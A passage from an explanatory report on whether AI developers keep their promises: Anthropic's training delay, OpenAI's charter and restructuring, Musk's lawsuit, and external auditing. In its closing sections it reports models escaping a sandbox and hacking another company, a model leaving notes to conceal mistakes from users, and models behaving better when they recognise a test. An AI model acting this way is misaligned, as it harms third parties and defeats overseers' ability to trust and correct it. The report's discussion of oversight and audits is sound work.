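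A company can rewrite a policy of this kind, much as Redis rewrote its licence, but people who relied on the old version cannot keep it in force by forking it. If the published rules were precise, though, weakening them leaves evidence, so people can compare the two texts and complain, which is more than they could do about a verbal agreement.

### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had moved staff to security and monitoring, and found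 and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capability before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next. He recommended that the law require the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long as Anthropic's own waiting period.

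*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a lead of three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had been a public company for less than two weeks, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading in a newly listed company proves little, but the rise does not suggest that shareholders saw the delay as a large sacrifice.

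The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much these measures would affect the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026) gives the group's median estimates in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Putting off one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks |
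| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-to-90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay achieves so little in this model because Anthropic's other research continues. A wait that applies to each new AI model does more because it recurs and interrupts the process by which AI speeds up its own development. The group assumed that the waiting periods would stay in force throughout that process. Its estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and it thinks its figure for the training delay is slightly too low. Its members also want a much longer international slowdown, so they were unlikely to be impressed by a six-week delay.

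Amodei and the forecasters can both be right, because he was describing how much the delay hurt Anthropic's competitive position and they were estimating how much time it gained for everyone else. The competitive harm is mainly what matters for judging Anthropic's good faith, since an unfaithful company would be less willing to accept it, but what matters for protection from dangerous AI is the time gained, estimated at two or three days.

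Other critics were harsher. Häggström had earlier compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei to be proposing slowing to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thought 85 was closer. If runaway improvement takes six more generations of Claude, which he considers an optimistic assumption, a 14-day wait for each generation would add 12 weeks in total.

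Häggström also quotes the promise, which says that Anthropic will adopt the waiting period "as an experiment". Anthropic could therefore end it at any time without breaking its word, although fourteen days is much easier to measure than 20% of OpenAI's computing power. Anthropic will also decide which models advance the frontier, and which research is aimed at making future models more capable. A team that used a new model to fix bugs in its training software might disagree with an outsider about whether that counted as such research.

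Most of the announcement reported something Anthropic had already begun. That makes it stronger evidence than a promise, because the company had started making sacrifices before it received any credit. It still claimed the credit as soon as it could. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the measures as demonstrating the company's belief in its legislative proposals, and writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that means a near-term sacrifice, sometimes does not, and at other times acts because circumstances leave it no choice. A sacrifice made under those circumstances is weak evidence of the company's intentions.

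The essay also contains a much larger assurance than the 14 days. Amodei writes that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the promise that people who fear a catastrophe would most like Anthropic to keep. It has no threshold or date and depends on what the company's leaders believe, so they could keep developing AI under almost any circumstances without breaking it.

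### Promises that outsiders never hear about

All of these assurances became public while they were still in force. Many others are made privately between a few people, and outsiders usually hear of them only when there is a dispute.

Several such promises have emerged from disputes at OpenAI. According to the New Yorker, Altman became chief executive after secretly agreeing with Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that he would resign if both thought it necessary. All three confirmed the pact existed, although Altman disputed the magazine's description and Brockman called the pact informal. OpenAI's board, whose job was to appoint and dismiss the chief executive, found out only later.

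The same article describes a promise to Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. While OpenAI was negotiating a deal with Microsoft, he asked Altman to preserve a clause in OpenAI's charter about joining forces with a competitor instead of racing it. Altman agreed. When the deal was about to close, Amodei found that the deal would let Microsoft block any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman said he did not remember this.

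Another private assurance came out in court in May 2026, when Murati testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Altman's statement was about the past, but like a promise, it was meant to persuade a colleague that she didn't need to check.

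Musk, Amodei and Murati all run or have run companies that compete with OpenAI, so they have reason to think badly of it. This problem is hard to avoid because the people who hear private promises are mostly colleagues and investors, and in this industry the ones who leave angry often start a rival. Murati's testimony is the best evidence of the three because she gave it under oath.

Cases like these are a poor basis for estimating how often developers break private promises, because broken promises are more likely to become public than kept ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI executives make 100 private promises and keep 90. People complain publicly about 8 of the 10 broken promises, and 2 of the 90 kept ones also become public. Anyone judging from those 10 public cases would conclude that executives break 80% of their promises, when they actually break 10%.

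The public may also underestimate how often developers break their promises. Kahn reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, under which they could lose shares they had already earned, and that they were not allowed to acknowledge the clause. If agreements like this silenced complaints about 9 of the 10 broken promises, while companies publicised 30 of the promises they had kept, the public would hear of 31 promises, one of them broken, and think that developers broke only 3%. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI later told the senators that it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements. But while employees believed that it might, their silence was not evidence that the company had kept its promises.

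### Which promises were kept?

The public promises are a fairer sample, though a small one.

| Assurance | How precise was it? | Who could check? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | A percentage, with no method of counting and four years to deliver | OpenAI's own staff | The team got far less; OpenAI says it is keeping the promise |
| The 2023 White House commitments | Often vague | Nobody had the job | Scores ranged from 13% to 83% in 2025 |
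| OpenAI's agreement not to train on FrontierMath | Clear about training, but unwritten | Epoch AI, roughly, with 50 unseen questions | No breach shown |
| Anthropic's policy of testing models before release | Defined levels and required precautions | Anthropic's own staff | Kept for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025; weakened in 2026 |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | At least six weeks, until January | Its staff, and perhaps outside assessors | Under way |
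| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A fixed number of days, "as an experiment" | Its staff, and perhaps outside assessors | Too early to judge |

Publicity alone did not make developers keep their promises. OpenAI announced its 20% compute pledge publicly, and the team still received less than promised. Publicity did make the failure more damaging, because reporters and senators could quote the pledge back to the company. When a promise is private, like the one Amodei says he received, only the person who heard it can complain if it is broken.

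Precision seems to matter more, provided that the assurance specifies how to measure what was promised as well as how much. Anthropic's staff knew in February 2025 which dangerous ability to test for and what the company would have to do if they found it. OpenAI's researchers had a number, but they could not have said in any quarter how much they were owed. A deadline helps for the same reason. Anthropic had to decide about Claude 3.7 Sonnet before releasing it, whereas OpenAI could put off its promise every quarter in favour of something more urgent, on the grounds that there were years left.

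There is limited evidence that outside checking helps developers keep their promises. The clearest kept promise in the table, the testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had no outside checker. Employees knew the rule, and the chief executive listened to them. OpenAI's employees also knew their rule and complained, but their managers refused them. So staff can detect a breach as well as anyone, but they can do little about it if the people who made the promise no longer want to keep it. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and the 14-day wait will be an early test of whether an outsider makes a difference.

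Another possible explanation for this pattern is that developers word a promise precisely when they already expect to keep it, and vaguely when they are not sure. Anthropic could be exact about its six-week delay because the delay had already started. If so, precision is more a sign of good intentions than a cause of good behaviour, and a reluctant company forced to make a precise promise might simply break it. The public would still benefit, because it would find out about the broken promise sooner.

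OpenAI could have made its 2023 promise in a form that outsiders could judge. It could have stated how many chip-hours it would provide by the end of each year and which projects would count, and paid an auditor to publish the total. This would not have been technically difficult, since the company already divided up its computing power every quarter.

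## Can a charter or a court hold a developer to a promise of shared benefit?

In December 2015, OpenAI's founders set up a charity and wrote their promise to share the benefits of AI into its founding document, which state officials can enforce in court. How firmly such a document binds a developer depends on who can sue, who can amend it and what outsiders can see.

### The non-distribution rule

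A non-profit may earn more than it spends, but it may not distribute the surplus to the people who control it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann made this rule central to his 1980 theory of non-profits. Directors and staff may still receive reasonable pay for their work.

Hansmann's explanation starts with people who cannot check what they are paying for. A donor who pays an organisation to feed strangers abroad never sees whether the food arrives, and the owner of an ordinary business could send less food and keep the difference. The managers of a non-profit cannot keep the difference, so they have less reason to cheat. People who gave money to SIAI or OpenAI were in much the same position as that donor.

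Founding a non-profit is also a fairly good signal that a founder intends to share the benefit, since founders who plan to get rich give up more by founding one than those who do not. But a founder who expects to move the valuable work into a company later gives up very little. The rule against distributing profits covers only money, so a founder who wants power over AI can have it as the head of a charity.

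A charter covers an organisation's future work and all its property, but members of the public usually cannot enforce it. In California, enforcement is mainly the attorney general's job. A charter also leaves founders free to keep their code secret, pay themselves salaries and set up a profit-making subsidiary. An open-source licence covers only the code already released, but people can go on using that code without a court's help.

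### What OpenAI promised at the start

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California, included its certificate of incorporation. The certificate committed OpenAI to funding technology that "will benefit the public", and added that OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". It stated that OpenAI was "not organized for the private gain of any person". It irrevocably dedicated OpenAI's property to its charitable purposes and barred directors and other private persons from benefiting from its income or assets. If OpenAI closed, any assets left after paying its debts would go to another charity or to the government.

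The promise about property is much firmer than the one about open source. OpenAI only had to "seek" to publish its technology, and only "when applicable", which the certificate does not define. A court would have found it hard to rule that OpenAI breached the promise by keeping any particular model closed.

The people who made the promise could also change it, because the directors were OpenAI's only voting members. They elected and removed one another, controlled the bylaws and voted on any change to the certificate. In August 2017 the directors were Altman, Musk and Chris Clark. By April 2020 OpenAI had amended the certificate. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the new purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The new certificate referred to distributing the technology for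 the public benefit but no longer mentioned open source.

OpenAI had been more definite in its 2016 application for tax exemption, where it wrote that it did not plan "to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". It also called regular sharing of its research "central to the mission" and said it would release software under open-source licences, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

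The founders had already discussed sharing less. In January 2016, less than a month after OpenAI's incorporation, Sutskever emailed Musk, Altman and Brockman in response to *Should AI Be Open?*, the article that Hibbard also answered. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. The "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" to the email, which also said that sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly the medium term because it would help with recruitment.

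Sutskever's position was coherent, and Bostrom's worries about releasing advanced systems support it. But it replaced a promise that outsiders could check, by looking for published code, with one they could not check.

The public learned of the email only in March 2024, when OpenAI published it to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk. Until then, members of the public who took OpenAI's early releases as evidence that it would stay open did not know that its chief scientist had privately described this openness as temporary.

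### The capped-profit company

By 2019 OpenAI wanted far more money than donors were giving. It set up a subsidiary whose investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit. Murray and Andhov (2026) report in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion over time.

The non-distribution rule still applied to the charity, but it did not stop the subsidiary from enriching the people who ran it. Brockman revealed in court in 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, nearly 800 times what Musk had donated.

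In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) argued that it had changed its structure to pursue its mission against intense competition from companies seeking private gain. This argument has some merit, because the non-profit's stake was worth about $130 billion by October 2025, and a charity that had refused outside investment might have had nothing to share.

The non-profit's board also kept the power to dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying that it had lost confidence in his candour. Microsoft and OpenAI's employees pressed for his return, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The board's legal right to dismiss him did not give it the means to run OpenAI without its staff, most of whom had threatened to leave.

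### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the charity from the business. The non-profit would pursue health care, education and science, and a new company would run OpenAI. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, reviewed the plan. Delaware's review began before the announcement, took more than a year, and ended in a formal statement that it did not object to a revised version (see Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)).

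The revised version was very different. The table draws on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Does the non-profit control the company? | Yes, including its management | No | It appoints the directors and can stop unsafe releases |
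| Will the non-profit govern AGI once OpenAI builds it? | Yes | No | No |
| What does the non-profit receive? | About 2% of the equity and all profit above the caps | Roughly 9–19% of the equity | 26% of the equity, and more shares if their value rises tenfold |

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the state's conditions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits, and the committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board.

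The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of mission, and must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review the change. A San Francisco court will settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

These terms are far more precise than "when applicable", and the directors can no longer rewrite them alone. But the Foundation's control lasts only while it keeps a special class of shares, and its board decides whether to give them up. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. If those directors are loyal mainly to the company, their power to appoint its board does little to constrain it. Other shareholders can also remove company directors by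 a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). The dismissal of Altman was the most obvious attempt to do so, and its failure rather supports Weissman's view.

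Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board. Selling might also help it judge safety questions impartially. At present, a cautious decision could lower the value of its main asset, and it will receive extra shares only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that these incentives could lead the Foundation to favour speed when the public needed caution.

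California's attorney general is a better enforcer than a donor because the office has a legal duty to protect charitable assets and a right to regular meetings with OpenAI. But the office also has an interest in the state's economy. The agreement begins with several paragraphs about jobs and economic growth in California, and one of the four changes that require notice is moving OpenAI's headquarters out of the state. An official who wanted to keep a large employer might be reluctant to take it to court.

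### What the profit cap was worth

Before 2025, the cap on investors' returns was OpenAI's clearest promise to share very large profits. The restructuring replaced it with an ordinary shareholding. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps, so outsiders cannot calculate exactly what the public gained or lost, but a hypothetical example shows how the two arrangements differ.

Suppose that investors had put in $10 billion, all with a cap of 100 times. They would have been entitled to the first $1 trillion that OpenAI paid out, and the non-profit to everything after that. With a 26% stake, the non-profit instead gets 26 cents of every dollar. If V is the total payout in trillions of dollars, the two arrangements are worth the same to the non-profit when

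V − 1 = 0.26V,

which gives a V of about 1.35. Below $1.35 trillion the non-profit does better with the stake. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the stake would bring in $260 billion and the cap nothing. If it paid out $10 trillion, the stake would bring in $2.6 trillion and the cap $9 trillion. (This ignores the non-profit's small earlier shareholding, employees' shares and the extra shares it may receive.)

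The public is therefore better off under the new arrangement if OpenAI becomes a very successful ordinary company, but worse off if AI produces the extraordinary wealth that the cap was meant for, unless the extra shares make up the difference. OpenAI has not said how many extra shares there would be. The people in the 2010 thread who worried about capture mostly had the second case in mind.

### Musk v. OpenAI

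Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and left the board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He also sued Microsoft for helping them.

A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. The recipient must use the property for that purpose. Musk had to show that his exchanges with Altman and Brockman had created such a trust, that the two men had broken it by restructuring OpenAI, and that he had sued in time. He asked for $150 billion for charity, Altman's removal from the board and an end to the for-profit structure.

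Musk made his gifts without a written contract. At a hearing in early 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had invested tens of millions of dollars without one. His lawyer, who put the amount at about $45 million, replied that the relationship between Musk and Altman had been "built on trust" (Fortune (2025)). Musk had relied on a private assurance, much as the LessWrong participant did with SIAI.

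OpenAI's bylaws did not help Musk either. They gave OpenAI "complete control and discretion" over how it used donations unless the board decided otherwise in a particular case. As a director, Musk could have asked the board to attach conditions to his own donations.

OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit for ever, that Musk knew this, and that his donations were unconditional. It said he had sued because he could not have sole control of OpenAI and wanted to help xAI, the competing company he founded in 2023. Musk's conduct partly supported OpenAI's account. In early 2018 he had proposed taking control of OpenAI through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary, or merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

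In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), OpenAI asked the judge to reject the charitable-trust, fraud and unjust-enrichment claims without a trial. In January 2026 the judge sent the case to a jury, although she thought the evidence on the charitable trust was unclear (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*).

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk, Altman and Brockman all gave evidence, as did Microsoft's chief executive and two of the directors who had dismissed Altman in 2023. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. She said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the verdict and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot (Goldman, 2026,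 *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

The jury found that the claims were brought too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose or whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary on the case, explains that timeliness was the first question on the verdict form, and jurors who found the claims too late did not need to go further. The verdict therefore does not prove that OpenAI kept faith with its donors or that it got away with theft.

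The time limit is a particular problem for promises about the distant future. Jurors found that any harm to Musk had occurred before cut-off dates that ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim, all before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. A donor who wanted to enforce the promise would have had to sue while OpenAI was still a research company with little profit to share, and OpenAI could have replied that it had not yet kept anything from anyone. Once a large amount of money was at stake, it was too late to challenge how OpenAI had arranged to divide it.

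California law gives its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, longer than Musk had. State attorneys general obtained binding conditions from OpenAI within about a year, while Musk had obtained nothing after more than two. Law professors Murray and Andhov concluded that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules for non-profits.

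Musk said he would appeal. The day after the verdict he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, because he could not normally appeal while his other claims in the same case, mostly about competition, were undecided. According to Mondaq, by August the judge had not granted this and he had not filed an appeal. She had also appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. (His companies' antitrust case against OpenAI, due for trial in Texas in March 2027, is separate, and so is xAI's appeal over trade secrets.)

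An appeal would probably not settle the main question either. Murray and Andhov expect an appeal court to consider only a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed. The judge suggested that Musk would struggle on appeal because that date was a question of fact. It might help him a little that the jury's verdict was advisory, which a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) said technically has "no standing" with a higher court, but the judge also made the same finding herself.

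### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, and so is Anthropic. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit it will pursue. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that such a company, unlike a conventional one, must advance its stated mission and consider everyone with an interest in what it does.

Delaware law requires less of public benefit corporations than their name suggests. Directors must balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others the company affects. They don't have to put that benefit first unless the charter requires it, as OpenAI's now does for safety and security. The law doesn't stop the company from paying all its profits to shareholders.

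Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance, and in a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The people who can sue to protect the public benefit would therefore usually gain more from a larger profit. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders. If the directors agree, an ordinary majority of the shareholders' votes can remove the benefit from the charter.

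The legal form protects directors who keep a costly promise, because shareholders cannot easily sue them for giving up profit, but it does much less to stop directors from breaking one. OpenAI is bound more tightly than the law requires because it cannot change its mission without the Foundation's written approval.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to solve the problem by giving outsiders control of its board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors.

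Anthropic's 2026 securities filing also describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and is held by a company owned by the seven co-founders. The share carries no right to profit. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that it will eventually lapse if fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 days.

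*The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first confidential draft of the filing left control with the trust and did not include the founders' share. A later draft gave the founders their majority. This is known because all seven drafts are now public. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had submitted its own filing confidentially, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026).

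This arrangement divides control between the trust and the founders. A sale of Anthropic, for example, would normally need approval from the board, where the trust elects most of the directors, and then from the shareholders, where the founders have a majority. Outside investors could not force a sale if either the trust or the founders opposed it. That should make it easier for Anthropic to keep a promise that costs its shareholders money.

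The outcome is less clear if the founders themselves change their minds. The trustees could replace a majority of the directors, but if the staff sided with the founders, the new directors might face the same difficulty as OpenAI's board in 2023. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that rule survived the stock-market listing and the founders' share counts in the vote, investors need the founders' support to weaken the trust, but the founders already hold half the votes required.

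Members of the public cannot enforce Anthropic's trust. Lawyers who advised on it wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce it, as could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. No state official has the kind of role at Anthropic that California's attorney general has at OpenAI, because Anthropic was never a charity.

The trust also affects only who chooses the directors. It gives the public no share of Anthropic's profits, whereas OpenAI's Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Someone who mainly fears a reckless decision may prefer Anthropic's arrangement, because the trustees have no money at stake, but anyone worried that a few people will keep the wealth has more reason to prefer OpenAI's.

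### The windfall clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, then at Oxford, proposed that AI developers sign a contract to give away part of their profits if those profits became extraordinarily large. They proposed measuring profits against the output of the world economy, so an ordinarily successful company would owe nothing.

Suppose a developer promises 20% of any yearly profit above 1% of world output, and that world output is $120 trillion. The threshold is then $1.2 trillion. A company that earned $100 billion would owe nothing, but one that earned $2 trillion would owe 20% of $800 billion, or $160 billion. (These rates are invented.)

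Signing such a clause costs a developer little today because it will probably never have to pay. Signing is therefore a poor signal of good faith, since a developer that did not intend to keep the promise would also think the risk small and would welcome the good publicity. The clause could still work as a commitment if a court would enforce it against a company that had become richer than most countries. Enforcement would be difficult, and the company would have a strong incentive to move its profits into a business that had not signed.

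The contract could at least promise the money to particular charities in several countries. Each charity could then have a right to sue, and the developer could agree not to amend the contract without the charities' consent. None of the other devices gives the intended beneficiaries this much power.

| Device | Who may sue | Who may amend it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original charter | Attorneys general; a donor whose gift created a trust, if the donor sues in time | OpenAI's directors | The charter and yearly tax returns |
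| OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California | The attorney general | The attorney general and OpenAI together | The agreement and a yearly report, but not every document that defines the safety committee's powers |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders with a large enough holding | The directors and a majority of shareholders' votes | The charter, and whatever else the company chooses or is obliged to publish |
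| Anthropic's trust | Anthropic and some large shareholders | A large majority of shareholders, under the rule described in 2023 | The powers described in the securities filing |
| Windfall clause | Whoever the contract names | Whoever the contract names | Profits, if the company publishes its accounts |

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was a kind of windfall clause, with the advantage that profits above the cap would have gone to a charity that controlled the company. Only that charity had a clear right to enforce the cap. Its directors agreed to give it up in 2025, when OpenAI was still far from making enough profit to trigger it, and the attorneys general did not object.

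## Can chosen examiners inspect a developer without publishing its code?

The critic in the 2010 LessWrong thread suggested letting trustworthy people study an AGI's code in a controlled environment, without taking a copy, instead of publishing it. The critic still worried that inviting examiners would reveal that the developer had something worth stealing. This objection is serious for a secret project but weak for OpenAI or Anthropic, since people already know what they are building.

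Unlike holders of an open licence, examiners who leave without a copy of the code cannot fork it or start a rival. They can only tell other people what they saw, so their value to the public depends on what the developer shows them and lets them publish. During 2026, the leading companies and their assessors were negotiating over both.

### What an examiner needs to see

Until recently, outside assessors mostly tested a finished model shortly before release, through an API, a connection that lets other people's programs send requests to a model on the company's computers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such tests miss a good deal. Serious harm may begin while a company uses a model internally, long before anyone outside can test it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its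 monitoring covers every place the model runs. And a model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become one of the assessors with deeper access. But the attack on Hugging Face supports the conclusion, because the behaviour behind that attack arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually begin testing.

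The table shows what an assessor can learn from each kind of access. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training.

| What the assessor can use | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model, through an API | How the model performs on the assessor's own tests | How it behaves when it does not recognise a test |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past them | How easily people can get past them |
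| The model's raw reasoning | Whether it considered cheating, or noticed the test | Anything it does not write down |
| Training code, data and checkpoints | What the company rewarded, and when a behaviour first appeared | Whether the company has supplied everything |
| Logs of internal use and monitoring alerts | What has already gone wrong, and whether the monitors noticed | Incidents that the logs missed |
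| Staff | What the records leave out, and where to look next | Whatever employees do not know or are afraid to mention |

Training records can reveal behaviour that tests of the finished model miss. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes during training that told later versions of itself to conceal mistakes from users. OpenAI published this itself, but an assessor who could only question the released model might never have found it.

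Miles Brundage, the first author of the 2020 report on verifiable claims, later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits. In January 2026 he and more than 30 other researchers published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes four AI Assurance Levels.

An audit at the lowest level, "limited assurance", typically takes a few weeks and covers one AI system. The auditors test several versions of the model through an API and see a small amount of private information about it and the decisions behind it. "Moderate assurance" takes months at least. The auditors can see part of the model's inner workings and remove all its safeguards. They also get samples of training logs, some of the training data, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and its unredacted safety cases (written arguments that a system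 is safe enough). They interview staff in several departments and do some of their monitoring continuously.

The scale continues to a fourth level, which would be "treaty-grade", meaning reliable enough for countries to base an international agreement on. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that the first level roughly matched existing practice.

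The levels measure how confident the auditors can be in their conclusion, not how safe the model is. A company could truthfully advertise that its model had undergone a high-level audit even if the model failed, or advertise a favourable result from an audit too brief to find much.

### Six days at OpenAI

The first big test of inspection in 2026 was unplanned. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software, and broken into at least one other company's systems. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the trouble began two months earlier, when models in training found a way to get unauthorised access to the internet.

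OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from another non-profit. They initially had two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, Mother Jones reported. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The resulting report on METR's website is titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI / Hugging Face hacking incident*.

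Three people could not read all the evidence in six days. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, which had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, added in August that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident, very hard to understand or missing key details. He said researchers had no good way to work out what a large group of cooperating AI agents was doing.

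This is the main practical weakness of the controlled room. Hibbard and Cascio hoped that open publication would bring many readers to a design, and a company that admits only three people loses that advantage. OpenAI could have admitted more investigators or given the three more time, though it could hardly have published everything they saw, since records of the attack would presumably have shown other people how to repeat it. The visit was too short to meet even the lowest of AVERI's levels.

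### The promises of September 2026

Anthropic promised in September to let independent assessors work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar pledge on 12 September. Anthropic soon announced that its first embedded assessors would come from the consulting firm Accenture.

The same month, President Trump met the leaders of the main AI companies and unveiled a document that OpenAI calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed it, promising to monitor what their systems could do and whether the systems followed human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the steps were voluntary, and the document was a sign that the government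 would not regulate the companies for now.

A company could keep a promise to work with an auditor by hiring one for a week and showing it very little. Altman's pledge was more demanding, because people know roughly what an employee of a technology company can do. Employees can talk to colleagues, read internal messages and look up documents that nobody has selected for them. When OpenAI announced its programme two months later, critics pointed out the differences within a day or so.

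### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. METR and Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI before. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them.

| Assessor | What it will investigate | What OpenAI will let it use |
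|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant code and data, results of training with the models' reasoning, and monitoring records |
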